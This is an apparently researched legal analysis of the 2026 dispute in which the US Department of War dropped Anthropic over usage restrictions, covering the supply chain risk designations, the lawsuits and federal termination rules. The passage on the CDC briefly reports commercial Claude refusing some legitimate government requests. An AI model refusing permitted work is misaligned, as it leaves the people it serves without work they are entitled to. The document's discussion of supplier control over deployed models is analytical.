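# When a government drops an AI supplier over usage restrictions: procurement, retaliation and compulsion

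## The dispute that raised the question, and the terms needed to follow it

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence sell their models to governments under usage restrictions, which are contract terms that bar the customer from using the models for certain work, such as mass domestic surveillance or weapons that kill without a human decision. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense refused to keep buying Anthropic's Claude models under two such restrictions. The Department, which now calls itself the Department of War and appears under that name in the court papers, went well beyond ending its purchases, and Anthropic sued. The dispute raises the question of whether a state may stop buying from a company because of the company's conditions, and at what point the state's response stops being a customer's choice and becomes punishment or compulsion.

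A government may generally stop buying from an AI supplier, and neither side in the American dispute denied this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Department of War move to another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), but the judge still described the Department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Legal problems arise from what else a government does, and why. If officials order a supplier's other customers to drop it, or put an official security warning on it because its chief executive criticised them in the press, they need authority that an ordinary customer does not have, and the law may not give it to them.

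### Buyer and sovereign

A state acts in two capacities that are easy to confuse. It buys goods and services such as fuel, software and legal advice, which is called procurement. It uses contractual power when it picks a supplier, negotiates terms, turns down a bid or ends a contract. It also makes and enforces rules that bind people whether or not they sell it anything. Taxing, licensing, fining and prohibiting are all uses of this sovereign power.

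A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a private customer with the same budget could do the same thing. An airline that dislikes a software company's terms can refuse to sign, let the old contract run out, or switch to a rival. It can also require its caterer, by contract, not to use that software on the airline's account. If it wants the caterer to stop using the software for other clients too, it has to negotiate, and the caterer can refuse. A state can order the caterer to stop using the software for all its clients, provided some law allows it.

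The test has limits. A government can be such a large customer that losing its business ruins a firm, even if no official orders anyone to do anything. Unlike an airline, a government is also bound by the constitution when it buys things, so an American public body that cancels a contract to silence a critic may violate the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. Whether the government is acting as a buyer or governing still matters in such cases, because American courts give it more discretion over its own contracts than over the general public. Some measures, such as excluding a supplier on security grounds, are hard to classify. Such an exclusion looks like a buyer's decision about its own computers, but it rests on a special statute and attaches an official finding to the company's name. Most of the litigation over Anthropic concerns a measure of this kind.

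### From first use to the deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, cleared Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified data. In July the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA and Anthropic announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Throughout this period, the terms for Department work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous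 warfare. These facts, like most of those that follow, come from the account of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the parties did not dispute them.

The terms became a problem in autumn 2025, when the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, under which the Department and its contractors could use Claude for anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, argued by email and exchanged draft language. Michael had little room to compromise after 9 January, when the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision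 into every Department contract for AI services.

Meanwhile the dispute became public. In January Amodei published a long essay that was partly about AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he gave The New York Times an interview on the same subject. News reports that winter carried both sides' positions, including Hegseth's remark that the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The publicity matters because much of the later argument is about whether the government reacted to Anthropic's contract terms or to its public statements about them, and by late February the two were hard to separate.

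Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not contest her account of the meeting. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Department would immediately designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds, and would bar it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth said, the Department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

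Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Department wanted.

### The posts of 27 February and the designations of 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social media platform, for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But the Department and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. He wrote that the government would not do business with the company again, and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

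A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He said he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that from that moment no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

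Trump's order concerned what the government itself buys, including purchases by agencies that had no part in the dispute. Hegseth's order to contractors was a third-party ban, meaning an order about what other companies buy with their own money, even for work unrelated to the military.

Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude for its staff. Over the following week the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

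The formal paperwork came after the announcement. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael argued for treating Anthropic as a risk. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which applies to the Department's national security systems. The other was 41 U.S.C. § 4713, as the appeals court confirms in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That section is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. Within days the Department's Chief Information Officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to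 write the prohibition into contracts with defence suppliers.

Anthropic later told the court that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This estimate comes from a party to the case, though the government submitted no competing figure for what would happen if the court lifted its protection.

### The two lawsuits

On 9 March Anthropic filed two court cases because the Department had invoked two supply chain laws, as Lawfare noted in its coverage of a July hearing. A company contesting an exclusion under § 4713 must petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) directly. Anthropic brought its other challenges in the federal trial court in San Francisco, against the § 3252 designation, the two posts, and what the agencies had done to carry them out.

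| Court | Supply chain statute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US District Court, San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | For Anthropic: preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, final judgment on 27 August |
| D.C. Circuit, Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | For the government: stay denied on 8 April 2026, petitions denied 2 to 1 on 25 September; Anthropic sought rehearing on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin first issued a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the earlier situation until the court can decide the case. It restored the situation as of the morning of 27 February. The Department did not have to use Claude and could still move to other suppliers by any lawful route. In August, Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on nearly all its claims. The company lost on its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some claims against agencies that had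 taken no part or had taken only interim steps. Lin declined the government's request to delay the permanent injunction for seven days.

The D.C. Circuit case, by contrast, went against Anthropic from the start. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, though it agreed to expedite the case and heard argument on 19 May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic received the Department's decision on a request to reconsider in early June. Later that month the court joined a second petition to the first. In the September ruling, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao voted to deny both petitions, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

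These outcomes are compatible because each court ruled on a designation made under a different statute. Lin's judgment does not affect the § 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not revive the one she struck down.

### Where the cases and the restrictions stand

The D.C. Circuit case is still open. Anthropic has asked for rehearing en banc, meaning by the full court instead of a three-judge panel. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case. The prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, that will not by itself lift the designation, because no court has ever suspended it.

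The trial court in San Francisco issued its final judgment in August, but the government has an appeal on file against the earlier preliminary injunction. It appealed on 2 April to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the final judgment, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government would probably appeal that as well. It is unclear whether it has done so.

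There is no sign of a settlement, and officials have sent conflicting signals about whether the administration wants one. On 2 September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic was "back on the right side". The next day Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk for the Department and for the defence industry, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). He was right that the § 4713 designation was still in force, but the § 3252 designation had ended a week earlier.

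A new contract with the Department also looks unlikely. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, a few weeks past the 180 days (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Some parts of the government have been more open to working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model with uses in cyber defence. News outlets reported that month that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, were starting to deploy it.

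As of late November 2026, the restriction in force is the § 4713 exclusion. It bars the Department and its contractors from using Claude in the Department's information systems, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the September opinion in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). MeriTalk summarises the effect on contractors as a bar on using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's final order permanently blocks the President's order to all agencies, the third-party ban and the § 3252 designation, but leaves the Department free to stop using Claude. A company that builds aircraft for the Air Force may therefore use Claude in its civilian business but must keep it out of its Air Force work. A civilian agency may choose whether to buy Claude, as it would with any other product.

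Since June, a presidential memorandum has barred every company that supplies AI to the military from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. The rule would bind Anthropic again if Claude returned to the Department's systems.

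## How a usage restriction works inside a government contract

An AI company can limit what a customer does with its model in three ways. It can have the customer promise not to use the model for certain work, train the model to refuse that work, or run software that monitors requests and blocks some of them. These methods work independently, so a model may refuse a task that the customer never promised to avoid, or carry out work that the customer promised not to give it. The two restrictions that Anthropic would not drop were promises, and much of the confusion about them comes from treating them as something built into the software.

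### Promises, training and monitoring

Anthropic uses all three methods on the commercial version of Claude but only some of them on Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Training shapes all of Claude's responses. In its September opinion, the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a set of general principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. Because these principles don't list specific forbidden tasks, neither Anthropic nor a customer can know in advance every request Claude will refuse.

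On commercial Claude, monitoring software looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a reduced version of this software gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The promises are in the usage policy. By January 2026, the policy for Department work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept the two disputed restrictions. Judge Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

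Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Department or to a defence contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud companies and the Department test each new model before it goes into use, with prompts that resemble the planned work. The government offered no evidence against this account in the San Francisco case.

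The D.C. Circuit majority described Claude differently, writing that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had stopped the model from doing work for government users more than once. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the majority was writing about training and Lin about the usage policy. But the difference affects what the Department could gain from an "all lawful uses" clause. Such a clause removes the customer's promise to follow the usage policy without preventing refusals that come from training. To address those, the contract would also have to require the company to supply a differently trained model.

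### How the terms reach the Department, and what happens if it breaks them

The Department had a direct agreement with Anthropic but mostly reached Claude through other companies. Some were cloud providers and other platform partners, which agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Department work. Others were prime contractors, which hold the main contract for a project and buy what they need from subcontractors. Michael's memorandum of 2 March likewise referred to the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

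A restriction in one contract can be missing from the next contract in such a chain. If a prime contractor accepts Anthropic's ban and then promises the Department any lawful use, it has promised rights it does not have. To avoid this, it must either repeat the ban in its own contract with the Department or persuade Anthropic to drop it. This is one reason a clause about the Department's contracts also affects AI companies that have no contract with the Department.

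The chain also affects who can sue. Under American contract law, a company can generally sue only the party it made the contract with, so if the Department misused a model supplied through a partner, Anthropic's claim would normally be against the partner. A company with its own procurement contract can claim against the government under the Contract Disputes Act. It first takes the claim to the agency's contracting officer, and can then go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Both mainly award money and would not normally order the Department to stop using the model. Standard federal terms require the contractor to keep working during the dispute.

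Even a company with a good claim for breach would have trouble pursuing it. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a partner, an official or the press. It would then have to show a financial loss, which is hard for a supplier whose customer has paid in full. A more useful response is to decline to renew the contract or to supply the next model. That possibility gives a customer who wants the newest model some reason to keep its promises, but it does not remedy a past breach.

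### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's instruction on "any lawful use" was in an AI strategy memorandum, one of three memoranda the Department issued on 9 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the main passage, which requires the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July, to put the standard wording into any Department contract for AI services.

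The memorandum is an order to officials. It binds a supplier only once the supplier signs a contract containing the clause, and a supplier may refuse to sign. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Department may negotiate its contract terms.

Hegseth also barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity as a main criterion in buying. So officials were to remove promises by changing the contract, and to deal with trained behaviour by testing models before purchase. But a benchmark for objectivity might not detect a model that answers every factual question truthfully and still refuses to help plan a strike.

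According to Defense One (2026), "any lawful use" means in practice that AI has to meet the legal standard the Department applies to force in general, whether or not a human uses it, and not a higher one because it is AI.

### Lawful uses that Anthropic's terms forbid

The two sides disagreed largely because Anthropic's terms prohibit some things that the law does not. One example is the purchase of data about Americans. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar records, gathered through phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for a purchase. Civil liberties groups dispute that reading.

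Suppose the Department buys location, browsing and shopping records on millions of Americans and has Claude combine them into a profile of each person. If the Department's reading of the law is right, an "any lawful use" clause permits this. Anthropic's terms would forbid it as mass surveillance, even though every record was legally bought. A human team could read only a small part of this data, which used to limit what anyone could do with it. Anthropic told the Department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

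The restriction on weapons has a different basis. The D.C. Circuit described a system in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike. No general federal statute forbids such a weapon. The main American limits are the laws of war and the Department's own Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the Department can rewrite. Anthropic objected that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That is closer to a manufacturer's load limit than to a view about military policy, and better models could make the restriction unnecessary. However, Anthropic also told the court that dropping the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", so reliability was not its only reason.

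| Use of the model | "Any lawful use" clause | Anthropic's terms for the Department |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed if lawful | Allowed |
| Profiling millions of Americans from purchased data | Allowed, on the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2021 reading of the law | Forbidden |
| Mass interception of Americans' calls without legal authority | Forbidden | Forbidden |
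| Lethal strikes without a human decision | Allowed within the laws of war and Department policy | Forbidden |

Anthropic's terms would clearly cover a profile of every adult in the country but not a search for one suspect under a warrant. Someone has to decide the harder cases in between, such as a search of 50,000 people who were near a military base, and the Department feared that Anthropic would be the one.

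### The "operational veto"

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic, by restricting lawful operations, "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that it had asked during the negotiations for a role in approving operational decisions. If that were so, a commander might need a company's consent in the middle of a battle. The government's evidence for this claim was a meeting, a remark and some refused prompts.

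Michael wrote in a declaration of 24 March that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department, at the meeting on 4 December 2025, that it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the policy.

This is the Department's best evidence, and Lin's answer does not fully rebut it. If a swarm of drones were approaching a ship and only an automatic system could respond in time, Anthropic's terms would require the crew to do without Claude, break the Department's promise, or phone Anthropic for permission. But the crew would need permission only for uses that the Department had agreed to give up. If an officer had skipped the call, Anthropic would have had no power to stop Claude from working as before.

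An unnamed Anthropic executive made the remark to one of the Department's software vendors, questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the ethics of the operation or something else. A supplier's question may well worry a customer during a war, but Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department before the February measures that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. That account is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memorandum, which describes the use as "clearly permitted" by the terms.

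In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution.

The CDC case shows that a model can obstruct legitimate government work without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Judge Katsas raised a similar worry at the May hearing, saying of Claude that "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a good reason to test a model carefully before relying on it, but a poor argument against the usage restrictions, because an "all lawful uses" clause would not have made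 the model answer the CDC's prompts. The government also conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only updates to the model. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that it feared Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivering it. Lin answered that the Department tests new models and decides when to install them. She also noted that this fear did not depend on the contract, since a company that had signed the Department's clause could still tamper with its next model.

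A broader version of the argument requires neither a remote switch nor a secret plot. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. The institute has a point about dependence. If the Department plans around one company's models and the company will not sell it the next one, the Department has a problem, and a usage restriction makes such a dispute more likely. Whether that amounts to a security risk in law depends on the wording of the two supply chain statutes.

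"Operational veto" is the wrong description of Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not halt an operation. It had a say, agreed in advance, over two kinds of use, and perhaps over exceptions to them. The phrase would fit much better if the Department used a model on the supplier's own servers, behind filters the supplier controlled, because the supplier could then block a request as it arrived.

### What other developers accepted

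Within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Department. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", a phrase that suggests technical protection in or around the model. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works, because he was writing about a direct competitor on the day he lost the customer.

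OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed with Amodei about who decides. He told employees on 3 March that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a partial transcript quoted on Techdirt's *anthropic* page. A technical layer could still interfere with the Department's work more than Anthropic's terms did, because it can block a request immediately instead of relying on the customer to keep a promise.

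Hegseth's January instruction covers every Department contract for AI services, so Google, xAI and any other developer that sells to the Department faces the same standard clause. A contract with that clause adds no limits on use, including for surveillance and weapons, beyond the law and the Department's own policies. Any other restraint has to come from how the developer trained the model.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, goes further than the January clause because it covers what a supplier is able to do as well as what the customer has promised. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to block a system that personnel depend on, or to alter it without approval. If "capability" means technical control, Claude Gov already complied on the facts Lin found.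 But an agency could also read the word to include a contractual right to object, in which case the usage restrictions themselves would conflict with the memorandum.

The same memorandum forbids national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban is close to the "any lawful use" standard, and it would probably not stop the Department from profiling Americans with data it had lawfully bought and authorised its staff to use. No one outside the government can enforce the ban, because the memorandum states that it creates no rights against the United States.

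## The ordinary ways a government stops buying

No company has a right to sell to the US government. The leading Supreme Court case is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). A 1936 law made federal suppliers pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their "locality". The Secretary of Labor, Frances Perkins, grouped whole states into single localities for the steel industry, and Lukens and other steel companies sued, arguing that she had misread the law. The Court declined to decide whether she had. It held that the companies had lost nothing they were entitled to, because the government, like a private business, has the power "to determine those with whom it will deal" and to set its terms.

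On this view the Department may insist on an "all lawful uses" clause and refuse to buy from anyone who rejects it.

The Court called the government's power "unrestricted", but Congress has since required competition for most federal contracts and allowed losing bidders to challenge the result. These rules affect how an agency picks a supplier, but they don't oblige it to keep one.

### Letting the business run out

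The simplest way to stop buying from a company is to not award it the next contract. An agency normally publishes its requirements, invites offers and judges them by the criteria it announced. A company that thinks the agency broke the rules can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or to the Court of Federal Claims. A company that wins its protest usually gets a new competition rather than the contract.

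A company can also protest the requirements before offers are due. If the Department demanded "any lawful use" in a competition, Anthropic could argue that the term shut it out without good reason. That argument has some support, because under the Department's long-standing procurement rules, officials should buy commercial software under the seller's usual licence. But the rules make an exception where the licence doesn't meet the government's needs, and a military that wants to use a model for every lawful task can plausibly say that Anthropic's licence doesn't.

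SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Department signed agreements with seven technology companies, but not Anthropic, to put their products on GenAI.mil. This would be a clear example of a government not awarding a contract if the Department had not already excluded Anthropic on security grounds.

If a contract is already running, the agency can let it expire. Many federal contracts last for a fixed period and include an option to extend them that only the government can exercise. In July 2025, for example, the Defense Logistics Agency exercised a five-year option worth up to $450 million with Stryker, a medical equipment company, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). If the agency had declined, Stryker would have had no claim unless it could show bad faith or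 a serious abuse of discretion.

An agency can also leave a contract in place and stop ordering. Under an indefinite-quantity contract, the government sets a maximum and promises to buy only a small minimum. The same Department of War notice lists a contract worth up to $464 million for maintaining an Air Force base in Oklahoma, for which the Air Force committed $15,000 at the start. In *Travel Centre v. Barram* (2001), a travel agency whose contract guaranteed only $100 of revenue complained that it had received far less federal business than the government had estimated. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in federal contract cases, held that the government owed the company nothing more once it had bought the minimum.

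A stop-work order is temporary. Under the standard clause, an official can order a contractor to halt work for up to 90 days, or longer if both agree, and must then either cancel the order or end the contract. If work resumes, the contractor can ask for more time and money to cover the delay. The National Nuclear Security Administration used stop-work orders against Anthropic in the first week of March.

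### Termination for convenience

The US government usually does not have to pay a supplier's lost profit when it ends a contract early without a good reason, because its contracts give it a right of termination for convenience. A private customer normally would have to pay it.

For larger fixed-price contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012) allows the government to end all or part of the work if the contracting officer, who has authority to sign and manage the contract, decides that this would serve the government's interest. The officer must deliver a notice stating how much of the work is ending and when. A cabinet secretary can press for a termination, but posting about it on X does not terminate the contract.

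The supplier recovers the price of finished work that the government has accepted. For unfinished work, it recovers its reasonable costs up to the termination and a fair profit on them. It can also claim the cost of cancelling subcontracts and preparing its settlement claim. It cannot recover the profit it would have made on the rest of the job, or wider losses such as a fall in its share price. Excluding settlement costs, the total cannot exceed the contract price.

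Contracts for commercial products and services have a simpler clause, which would suit most sales of AI models. The supplier gets a share of the price proportional to the work it has done, plus reasonable charges caused by the termination.

A large rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, began in 2025 but has kept these rules. The edition effective from 13 March 2026 still has the fixed-price clause under its old number, with wording from April 2012. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 49 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), the interim version of the rewritten rules, also keeps the sections on profit and losses at their old numbers. In June 2026 the government proposed formal rules to replace the interim ones. These would give suppliers less time to claim what they are owed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter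 Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026).

### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Courts limit termination for convenience, though suppliers rarely benefit from the limit. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised a company its pest control work at housing in San Diego, then had someone else do the work more cheaply, an option it had known about when it signed. The government argued that this was a termination for convenience. The Court of Claims disagreed, reasoning that if a buyer can drop a deal for a reason it already knew at signing, it never really promised anything. The lead opinion would have allowed termination only where circumstances had changed since the award.

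That test would have given Anthropic a decent argument. The Department knew about the usage restrictions when it made the July 2025 award, then changed its own policy in January. It is debatable whether that policy change counts as a change of circumstances.

The Federal Circuit rejected most of this argument in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired Krygoski to demolish an abandoned airfield and missile site in Michigan. After learning that the site held far more asbestos than it had estimated, the Corps ended the contract so that other companies could compete for the bigger job. The court upheld the termination, declined to apply the changed-circumstances test, and confined *Torncello* to cases where the government signs a contract it never intends to honour.

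A supplier can still win by proving bad faith, but this is hard because courts presume that officials act honestly. In *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002), the Federal Circuit required clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption, and described the usual proof as evidence of a specific intent to injure the supplier. Most suppliers have no such evidence. The relevant emails are in government files, and an official who dislikes a contractor can usually also point to a price or performance problem. A supplier that succeeds does not get its contract back, only damages, which may include lost profit on the work the government had promised to buy.

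Anthropic would have had better evidence than most suppliers that officials meant to injure it, since Hegseth publicly accused it of "betrayal" as he announced the break. But the Department could answer that it wanted a model without restrictions and would have dropped any supplier that refused to provide one. Neither side would have an easy case under the contract rules alone. A supplier claiming that the government ended a contract to punish speech faces a different test, and need not prove that officials set out to injure it.

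### Termination for default

An agency can end a contract for default, or "for cause" in a commercial contract, when the supplier fails to do what it promised. The supplier then loses its right to payment for unfinished work and may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. The failure also stays on its record when it bids for other contracts.

Because the consequences are harsher, the government has to prove the default. In *Schlesinger v. United States* (1968), the Navy, under pressure from a Senate subcommittee, had ended a contract for caps. The supplier was late, but the Court of Claims still set the default termination aside because the Navy had not decided for itself whether the lateness justified ending the contract. When a default termination fails, courts generally treat it as one for convenience and award the supplier the smaller payments described above.

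Anthropic would not have defaulted by refusing new terms, because a supplier that declines to amend a contract is still performing the existing one. Some federal contracts let officials order changes without the supplier's consent, but only within the general scope of the work. The standard commercial clause requires both sides to agree to changes in writing, so the Department could not have deleted the two restrictions from a commercial contract without Anthropic's agreement.

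### What kind of agreement Anthropic had

The July 2025 award was an other transaction agreement rather than a standard procurement contract. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) used the phrase "contract awards", but the Department's formal notice of the same day describes a "prototype, other transaction agreement", and Anthropic's announcement described it the same way.

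An "other transaction" is a flexible agreement that Congress allows some agencies to use outside the normal procurement system. NASA received the first such authority in 1958. The Department of Defense uses these agreements heavily for prototypes. It spent more than $37 billion through other transactions from 2019 through 2021, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Issues Updated "Other Transactions Guide"* (Bell, 2024).

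The standard clauses on termination and payment do not apply automatically, and neither does the claims process under the Contract Disputes Act. The parties may copy these protections into their agreement but do not have to (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). Whether the government or the supplier can leave, and what leaving costs, depends on what they negotiated. The Department normally includes a right to terminate in such agreements, but its notice of Anthropic's award does not include the terms.

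The notice shows that the Department obligated, or legally committed, only $1,999,998 of the agreement's $200 million value when it made the award. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025), last updated in August 2025, shows the same total and an end date of 14 July 2027. Unless the Department added money later, it could have ended the agreement with only about $2 million committed.

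It is unclear whether the Department formally ended the agreement. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that Hegseth had cancelled it. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government argued in the San Francisco case that none of Anthropic's federal contracts had yet been terminated. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the Department had stopped using the agreement without formally terminating it.

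### A worked example

The figures here are invented to illustrate the difference between a ceiling and a debt. They assume a standard fixed-price contract, not an agreement like Anthropic's.

Suppose the Department awards an AI company a contract with a ceiling of $200 million and a guaranteed minimum of $2 million. It places two orders, one for $8 million and one for $22 million. The company completes the first, and the Department accepts the work and pays for it. The company expects to spend $20 million on the second order and keep $2 million as profit, which is 10% of its costs. It has spent $10 million on that order when the Department terminates the contract for convenience.

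| Item (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| First order, completed and accepted | $8.0 million |
| Costs so far on the second order | $10.0 million |
| Profit of 10% on those costs | $1.0 million |
| Cost of preparing the settlement claim | $0.5 million |
| Total the company is entitled to | $19.5 million |
| Already paid | $8.0 million |
| **Still owed** | **$11.5 million** |

The company does not receive the other $1 million of profit it expected from the second order, or anything for the $170 million that the Department never ordered. The ceiling limited how much officials could order but did not oblige them to order more than the $2 million minimum. A company that told its investors to expect $200 million had no guarantee of receiving it.

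The result would be similar under the commercial clause. If the second order were half finished, the company would get half the order's price, or $11 million, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination.

Under the fixed-price clause, a company that was heading for a loss is paid less, so that it can't use a termination to escape a bad bargain. Suppose the second order would have cost $27.5 million in total. The price covers only 80% of that, so the company gets 80% of the $10 million it spent, and no profit. Its payment for the unfinished work falls from $11 million to $8 million.

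The figure could be very different under an other transaction agreement. If the parties had agreed on payment only at set milestones, and the company had not reached the second one, it might get nothing for half-finished work.

### When the supplier wants to leave

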